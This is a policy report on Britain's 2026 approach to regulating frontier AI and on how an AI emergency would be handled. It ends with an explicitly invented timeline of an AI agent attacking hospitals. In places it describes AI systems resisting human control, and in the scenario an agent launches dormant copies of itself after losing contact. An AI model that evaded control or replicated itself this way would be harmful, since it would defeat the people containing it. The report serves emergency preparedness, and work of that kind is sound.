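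At Labour's autumn conference Narayan said he still saw no need for a law and was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reports. He argued that Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission usually risks a lawsuit from the owners rather than prosecution. Copyright law also doesn't cover how dangerous the finished model is. The infrastructure argument is better, but it applies only to building superintelligence in Britain, not to foreign models being used to attack British hospitals.

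On 1 October Narayan was looking for a middle course between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). On 19 October the government added its AI clause to the cyber bill, less than seven weeks after refusing to include developers in it.

Burnham then went further in public than any of his ministers had. On 30 November he warned MPs of a dangerous tipping point and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office gave the committee the job of unlocking AI's opportunities and managing the technology safely. A committee led by the Prime Minister can settle arguments between departments, but it has no legal powers of its own.

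In a BBC interview six days later, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a British testing law. Constantin notes that this followed a week of warnings from the Prime Minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. The government's view of a frontier AI law had hardly changed between January and December, even though its view of the danger had changed a great deal.

### The pressure to act, and the reasons to wait

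The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the danger visible to ordinary people. Officials took online welfare and pension services down as a precaution on 26 November, though payments continued (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI, which went further than Downing Street's written statement, but he did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

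The attack is a weaker argument for a frontier AI law than it first appears. If the attackers used cheap models to exploit old weaknesses, as the NCSC said most attackers were doing that month, better defences would have helped more than rules for OpenAI. Burnham's immediate response was along those lines: an investigation, a review of every department's cyber defences, and a promise to review whether the cyber bill should cover government services.

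The incidents involving AI agents are more relevant to developers. By October, agents from American developers had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Breese also mentions the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies had failed to act responsibly. In its letter to Burnham, AISI added a reason not to wait for certainty, warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only "once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

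The government also faced pressure from its own MPs. Seven of the 11 members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are Labour MPs, including its chair, so ministers could not dismiss its November report as an opposition attack. Ministers also missed the human rights committee's 14 November deadline for a response and had still not replied by 17 November.

By the end of July, more than 125 MPs and peers supported ControlAI's call for the government to recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). On 11 September, more than 70, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter asking Burnham to back Sobel's ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Only 11 MPs had signed the shutdown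 clause in June. The lists are not strictly comparable, because peers could not sign a Commons amendment, but they suggest that it is easier to find supporters for a warning than for a particular law.

On the other side, Britain hopes for growth and wants data centres, investment and a share of the new industry. In *Prepare or decline*, Kendall (2026) argued on 30 November that AI had still not been a top priority for the government. Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, said in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* that democracies that failed to embrace AI could fall behind authoritarian states.

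Dependence on American companies also makes ministers cautious. Chatham House says Britain has tended for two decades to put its relationship with Washington first in technology policy. Reynolds's fear of losing access to the newest models comes from the same dependence. But Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed that Britain's complete reliance on American and Chinese models was a reason to invest in its own as well as to regulate.

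The industry's influence was mixed. Burnham told MPs that "even they", the companies, were becoming worried, according to the transcript published by Byrne, but that does not mean they wanted a British statute. Companies also have close links with the people who advise ministers. In September the chair of the Commons science committee questioned Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic, in a letter published by the House of Commons. Clifford had been the Prime Minister's AI adviser and was staying on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

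### The other parties

The Conservatives mainly warn against overregulation. On 20 May their technology spokeswoman, Julia Lopez, asked ministers to guarantee that Britain would not align with any EU technology rules, including the AI Act (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). On 7 July the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, said AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulated (Koopman, *Kemi Badenoch*, 2026). The party is not united, since Conservatives signed both the shutdown clause and the September letter.

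The Liberal Democrats are the largest party pressing for more rules. Their 2024 manifesto promised a regulatory framework for AI across the economy, and two of their MPs sit on the business committee. In the June debate on the cyber bill, their spokeswoman spoke mainly about reliance on American cloud companies, the responsibility of company boards and election security, according to UK Parliament. The Greens' 2024 manifesto supported a precautionary approach in line with Europe's. SNP politicians signed the September letter. Reform UK has promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which suggests it would be wary of another law giving regulators power over American technology companies.

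A change of government could also alter the legal position. Reform and the Conservatives want to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, and in November Badenoch told Conservative candidates to sign a "covenant" on it. If Parliament then repealed the Human Rights Act, an AI company would lose its main protection for property. The company could still argue that an order was unfair or irrational, or that the Act authorising the order required proportionality.

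The Commons has not voted on a shutdown power. On 16 June it voted on three other changes to the cyber bill, and UK Parliament records that the government won each time:

- A strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology lost by 77 votes to 255.
- A register of foreign states that threaten British cyber security lost by 151 to 258.
- A limit on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial lost by 162 to 246.

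The bill then passed its third reading without a vote. Its critics would have needed 43 MPs to switch sides to win even the closest of the earlier votes. An AI power could therefore get through the Commons fairly easily if ministers proposed it, but backbenchers would struggle to impose one. Sobel's superintelligence bill faces the same problem because he introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher propose a law in a short speech. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help.

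### What the public wants

Most people in Britain support more control of AI when pollsters ask about it directly. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents, and 88% said it was important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. When asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation.

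YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a campaign group. The survey found that 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI more intelligent than humans. However, ControlAI chose the questions, and few people will say they oppose proof of safety. None of the questions mentioned a drawback. Support might be lower if people had to choose between a safety review and getting the newest models at the same time as Americans.

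Both surveys took place long before the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support. But it is unclear how many people would change their vote over frontier AI. *UK Compass*, an analysis of British voters, reports that 74% believe AI will reduce the number of jobs, while 59% worry about its effect on mental well-being and 57% about personal freedom. It argues that people mostly encounter AI through pricing, hiring and appointments, and may not call it AI. A minister could respond to those worries without doing anything about models that can hack a hospital's computer systems.

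NatCen, the research centre behind the British Social Attitudes survey, cites studies suggesting that political ideology influences support for regulation more than self-interest does. Opposition to an AI law could therefore grow along party lines once there was a bill to argue about.

### Promises, options and refusals

By 7 December 2026 ministers had taken the following positions:

| Position | Measure | Date |
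|---|---|---|
| Committed | Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 30 November |
| Committed | Amend it to require a review of whether it should cover government services | 30 November |
| Committed | Publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December | 30 November |
| Committed | Publish AISI's proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami | 30 November |
| Considering | Restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security | 4 September |
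| Considering | Have companies report serious incidents and near misses | 12 October |
| Refused | A ban on developing superintelligence | September |
| Refused | A power to shut down AI systems or data centres | 11 September |
| Refused | A British law requiring independent tests of frontier models | 6 December |

Some of the commitments are limited. For example, ministers have promised only to review whether government services should follow the bill's rules. According to the Prime Minister's Office, £500 million from the Budget will pay for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better security for public services such as hospitals and schools. The last spending review had already provided £200 million. The money could pay for more testers at AISI, but it would not give them a right to access models.

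The refusals are not necessarily permanent, as the reversal over the cyber bill showed. Ministers normally reply to a select committee within two months, so their reply on the ten gaps identified by the business committee should be due by about 18 January 2027. It could show whether ministers, having refused a testing law, would also refuse lighter duties, such as incident reports.

If ministers change their minds, a company fighting an order to delay its model could quote their earlier statements in court. It could point to the Cabinet Office's line that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and Reynolds's view that no country could pass such a law alone, and argue that the government had thought the order would not work. Ministers could answer that a limited delay has a different purpose, or that the evidence has changed, but they would be more convincing if they had explained this to Parliament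 before the dispute began.

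## How would the first days of an AI emergency be handled?

By December 2026 ministers had refused both a shutdown power and a testing law. If an AI emergency began that month, they would have to rely on existing powers and on the crisis system that Britain uses for floods, terrorist attacks and pandemics. The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025) describes that system. The system covers every kind of crisis, so officials could start using it without a special plan for AI.

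### Who would be in charge?

Hospitals, councils, the police and other local responders deal with most emergencies themselves. If the effects spread, a lead government department coordinates the national response. In the most serious crises, ministers from several departments make joint decisions in COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Cabinet Office staff watch for new threats around the clock. If they are unsure whether a crisis is serious enough for COBR, the guidance generally favours activating it and standing it down later. This approach suits an AI attack because the attack might look like an ordinary computer failure at first.

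| Who | Main job in an AI emergency | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other local responders | Protect patients and isolate their own networks | They may not know that others are under attack |
| Lead department | Coordinates the response and answers to Parliament | Its staff may know little about AI |
| COBR | Agrees on a plan and settles disputes between departments | It has no legal powers of its own |
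| NCSC | Works out how the attack operates and advises the victims | It cannot order a company to act |
| AISI | Advises on what the model can do | It has no statutory powers |
| Police and National Crime Agency | Find suspects and seize machines | They need a suspected crime or a danger to life |
| Regulators | Order victims to repair weak security | Most of their work comes after the attack |

Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told a UK parliamentary committee that crises have to be run through departments because departments hold the statutory powers. COBR can agree that someone should disconnect a server, but a minister, a police officer or the company still has to do it lawfully.

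The lead department is supposed to deal with both the cause of a crisis and its main effects. In the UK-hosted case, the health department is the obvious choice because the effects are in hospitals, but the cause is an AI agent in a commercial data centre, far outside that department's normal work.

In July 2026, Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also spread the relevant expertise more widely. AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while telecoms went to the culture department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) reports a warning from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that the departments taking on this work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention.

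When it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office takes charge until the Prime Minister's Office chooses one. The Cabinet Office now includes AISI, so it could run the meetings and provide the AI expertise. This should save time, but the NCSC would need to challenge AISI's advice so that ministers did not depend on one organisation's view.

### What has Britain built for AI?

On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes. One covers AI biosecurity, including preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons. The other will build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not say how much money each would receive or when the response capability would be ready.

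The October work by the NCSC and AISI on such incidents was also at an early stage, and the Cabinet Office acknowledged that it would need new expertise. If companies had to report near misses, a response team could prepare for an emergency such as an attack on a hospital by studying how agents had escaped and which controls had stopped them.

The government launched its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. It had originally planned to publish the document by the end of 2025, according to Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026) lists several measures that could affect an AI emergency:

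- £60 million for Cyber Shield, a programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks.
- Targeted support for businesses during significant cyber incidents.
- Easier access to evidence for police, and a new Cyber Risk Order to control the behaviour of people who pose a serious cyber threat.
- A ban on ransom payments by public bodies, which would prevent a hospital from paying attackers to restore its systems.

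The ransom ban is the plan's main new legal obligation. According to Martin in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, the plan gives cloud and telecoms companies no new duties beyond those in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It therefore does not solve the problem of a data centre that cannot quickly isolate one customer.

Most of the plan asks organisations to improve their defences voluntarily. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, argues that AI is exposing old weaknesses and that guardrails on AI alone will not fix them. Better defences are a good response to attackers who use cheap models against unpatched systems, but voluntary appeals have a poor record. When the government launched a cyber pledge in July, fewer than 15 companies in the FTSE 350 index of large listed firms signed it, even though ministers had written to every company in the index.

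### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's framework

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent British think tank, published a framework for AI security incidents in September 2025. It took Britain's approach to biological security as its model. Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists four objectives:

- *Anticipation:* the government obtains information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
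- *Prevention:* the government and companies take proportionate steps against known threats.
- *Preparation:* the whole of society regularly tests its readiness, with leading AI companies taking part.
- *Response:* ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly during an incident.

The think tank claimed that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It wanted an AI bill that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models.

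The claim is too broad when the AI is hosted in the UK, because the police can seize machines and ministers may be able to use a national security notice. It is much fairer before release, or when a developer abroad refuses to help. More than a year later, the government had begun preparing for an emergency but had not obtained the response powers the think tank wanted.

### What does the research recommend?

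*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately resists human control. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. If a system adapts and resists, officials would escalate in steps. They might first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks, and cut power only to prevent a far greater catastrophe.

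In both cases, responders should contain the system and keep it contained until they have removed the threat. Otherwise a dormant copy could restart the attack as soon as they reconnected the network.

The UK-hosted case does not fit this framework perfectly, because criminals are directing the agent, at least at the start. But officials might not know in the first few hours whether anyone was still in control. An arrest might end the attack if someone was, but otherwise the agent could continue even after the whole group was in custody. The police should therefore start looking for the machines running the agent without waiting to find the criminals.

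*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why it is safe enough. Anything that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most, and the agency could coordinate containment and demand information. This definition would cover many near misses, but the regime would not help with an open-weight model that criminals had altered, since they would be unlikely to report themselves.

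Developers could also help with planning by giving the government scenarios for tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a method that could produce these scenarios by tracing how failures of control could lead to harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols.

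These works propose plans but don't show how well a plan performs under pressure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists two relevant criteria for governments: whether they have held emergency exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether they have reviewed incidents afterwards. Britain can cite AISI's published investigation of its own incident, but the government is not publicly known to have rehearsed an agent attack on hospitals.

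A useful exercise would include the people who would have to act, such as engineers from a hosting company, police officers and a Judicial Commissioner. The organisers should not tell participants at the start that AI is involved. The organisers should also measure how long it takes to find and disconnect one customer's machines, because senior officials who only discuss this step could easily assume it takes five minutes.

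### A constructed timeline of the UK-hosted case

The following timeline is invented. It begins at 2am on a Saturday and assumes the law as it stood in early December 2026, with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill not yet in force. In it, attackers run altered copies of an open-weight model in British data centres.

### Hour 1: two hospitals lose their records

At 3am, doctors at two hospital trusts in Yorkshire cannot open patient records. Managers know someone has broken into their networks, but not who, how or from where. They phone the NHS's cyber security staff, the NCSC and the police. The doctors switch to paper, and ambulances take some patients to other hospitals.

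The hospitals' IT suppliers would normally help without an order. Each trust can disconnect its own network, so nobody needs a special legal power yet.

The main danger is that everyone treats this as two ordinary ransomware attacks. While separate teams work on each hospital, the agent is already exploring three more. Staff at one of those have noticed strange logins, but the existing rules give the trust up to 72 hours to report a serious incident, so they leave the report until Monday.

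### Hour 6: the attack has an address

By 8am five trusts have lost systems. NCSC analysts compare the hospitals' records and trace the commands to one internet address, which belongs to a hosting company in Manchester. When an attempt fails, a different one follows almost immediately, which suggests an AI agent but does not prove it.

The UK government gives a cyberattack on the health and social care system as an example of a crisis that arrives with little or no notice, so the Prime Minister's Office would very probably activate COBR. Officials would normally meet before ministers did. The health department would lead, and AISI would advise on whether the agent could copy itself or change its methods.

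Meanwhile, an NCSC official calls the hosting company. The company checks that the call is genuine, finds the customer and disconnects its four servers at 9.40am. If the company had hesitated, the police could have entered the building while government lawyers prepared a national security notice and contacted a Judicial Commissioner.

The address could still be misleading, because the attackers might have taken over an innocent customer's server. Disconnecting the server would be right anyway, since it is attacking hospitals, but the police might waste hours investigating the customer.

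Officials also have to decide whether to watch the agent before disconnecting the servers. Another hour of observation might reveal a second copy, but the hospitals could lose more systems in that time. With patients in danger, officials should normally disconnect the servers and look for other copies afterwards.

### Day 1: a second data centre

The attacks stop on Saturday morning, then resume at 6pm from a data centre in Slough. Its owner provides only space, cooling and electricity. The machines belong to a small hosting company that is not answering its phone.

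The police, who seized the servers in Manchester, have given AISI a copy of the agent. AISI's researchers examine it on computers with no internet connection, a precaution that is more important after AISI's own incident in the summer. They find an instruction to start another copy after eight hours without contact, which explains the delay. There may be a third copy.

The NCSC warns its foreign counterparts and asks for help from the model's original developer, whose engineers might know how to recognise the model or make it fail. The building's owner is willing to talk but fears being sued if it disconnects the wrong customer.

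A national security notice may not bind a landlord, so police entry is the better choice. When officers arrive, though, they find hundreds of similar machines and no list showing which customer uses each one. The landlord could cut off the small hosting company's whole room, but this would also disconnect a supplier of pharmacy software.

If the owner refused to cooperate, ministers could consider emergency regulations, which lawyers could finish that night if they already had a draft. In this version of the scenario, the police reach an engineer at the hosting company at 1am on Sunday, and the engineer identifies the machines an hour later.

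By then a fake video shows the Health Secretary telling people to avoid every hospital in England. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have warned that people use AI to spread disinformation after major incidents (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The government should quickly publish a list of the affected hospitals and say which services are open, even if it cannot yet explain the attack.

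### Day 3: when is it safe to reconnect?

It is now Tuesday, and nobody has seen a new attack for two days. Officials know how the agent got into four of the five trusts, but not whether it left hidden access behind. They have not found a third copy.

Hospital staff want their systems back because working on paper endangers patients. Test results arrive late, and doctors may not know which drugs a patient takes. But if engineers reconnect everything at once, a hidden AI agent could spread again. They could instead reconnect one small trust first, watch its network for several hours and then move on to the next.

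Large cloud companies would probably search their own systems for the agent's software if the NCSC told them what to look for. Smaller companies might lack the staff to do this or worry about their customers' privacy. Investigators would then seek court orders for payment records and use the agreement with the United States to request data from American email providers. These powers help identify the attackers but may take too long to stop another attack.

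Some hospitals might be unable to recover quickly, even if ministers ordered them to. A senior official in the Government Cyber Unit told the Lords National Resilience Committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience" (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). A trust that had never tested its backups might discover during the emergency that they did not work.

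Officials could also miss a copy that the agent has modified if they search only for the exact software found in Manchester and Slough.

### Day 30: the cause is clear, but not the culprit

A month later, investigators can explain most of the attack, but they may still not know who ordered it. COBR has stood down. The health department is dealing with postponed operations, and officials have started the review that must follow a COBR response.

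The hosting company in Manchester has voluntarily tightened its checks on new customers. The police are still tracing payments and asking foreign police for help. If they find a suspect abroad, ministers might impose sanctions. Regulators can order the hospitals to fix their security, but any emergency regulations made on the first night would have expired by now.

The review could fail if the people involved worry more about blame than about preventing the next attack. A hospital manager who expects a fine may reveal as little as possible, and the data centre's lawyers may advise its engineers not to talk. The government could let people report mistakes confidentially, while still allowing prosecution for deliberate wrongdoing.

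Parliament might also rush through a broad AI law in response. A law could be justified, but much of the delay in Slough happened because nobody had a list of the machines.

### What would have to be ready?

The NCSC would need a list of contacts who could act at any hour, one at every significant hosting company, data centre and frontier developer. The list should include companies that rent space in other companies' buildings. Officials should test it with unannounced calls and keep a copy they can read without the internet.

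Without preparation, a minister could sign a valid order that nobody knew how to carry out. Data centre operators would need up-to-date records of which customers were using which machines. AISI would need isolated computers powerful enough to run a captured model, and hospitals would need to keep their network records where the attackers could not delete them.

Government lawyers could draft a national security notice, a warrant application and short emergency regulations in advance, leaving blanks for names and addresses. They could also work out which data centre owners probably count as telecoms operators. A Judicial Commissioner would have to be available at night.

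An attack that lasted three days would exhaust a small team, so AISI and the NCSC would need enough people for several shifts. AISI's researchers may be excellent at testing models but have little experience of advising ministers during a crisis. The government could give some outside engineers security clearance and include them in exercises beforehand, then call on them when its own staff needed help.

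Officials also need a threshold for acting on uncertain evidence. Suppose an attack causes £5 million of harm an hour, including a value placed on the harm to patients. Disconnecting a suspected customer would stop it if the suspicion is correct, but would cause £50,000 of harm an hour if the customer is innocent. If *p* is the probability that officials have the right customer, disconnection is worthwhile when:

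*p* × £5 million > (1 − *p*) × £50,000

This is true once *p* is above about 1%. If the suspected customer were another hospital, and disconnecting it by mistake would cause £2 million of harm, officials would need to be about 29% sure. Closing the whole site would cut off the other customers even if the suspicion were correct. If that cost them £4 million an hour, officials would need to be more than 80% sure that the attackers' machines were inside.

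These figures are invented, and nobody could calculate the probability precisely during an attack. But ministers could agree in advance on rough thresholds for different kinds of customer, so that an official on a night shift would know when to act without waiting for COBR.
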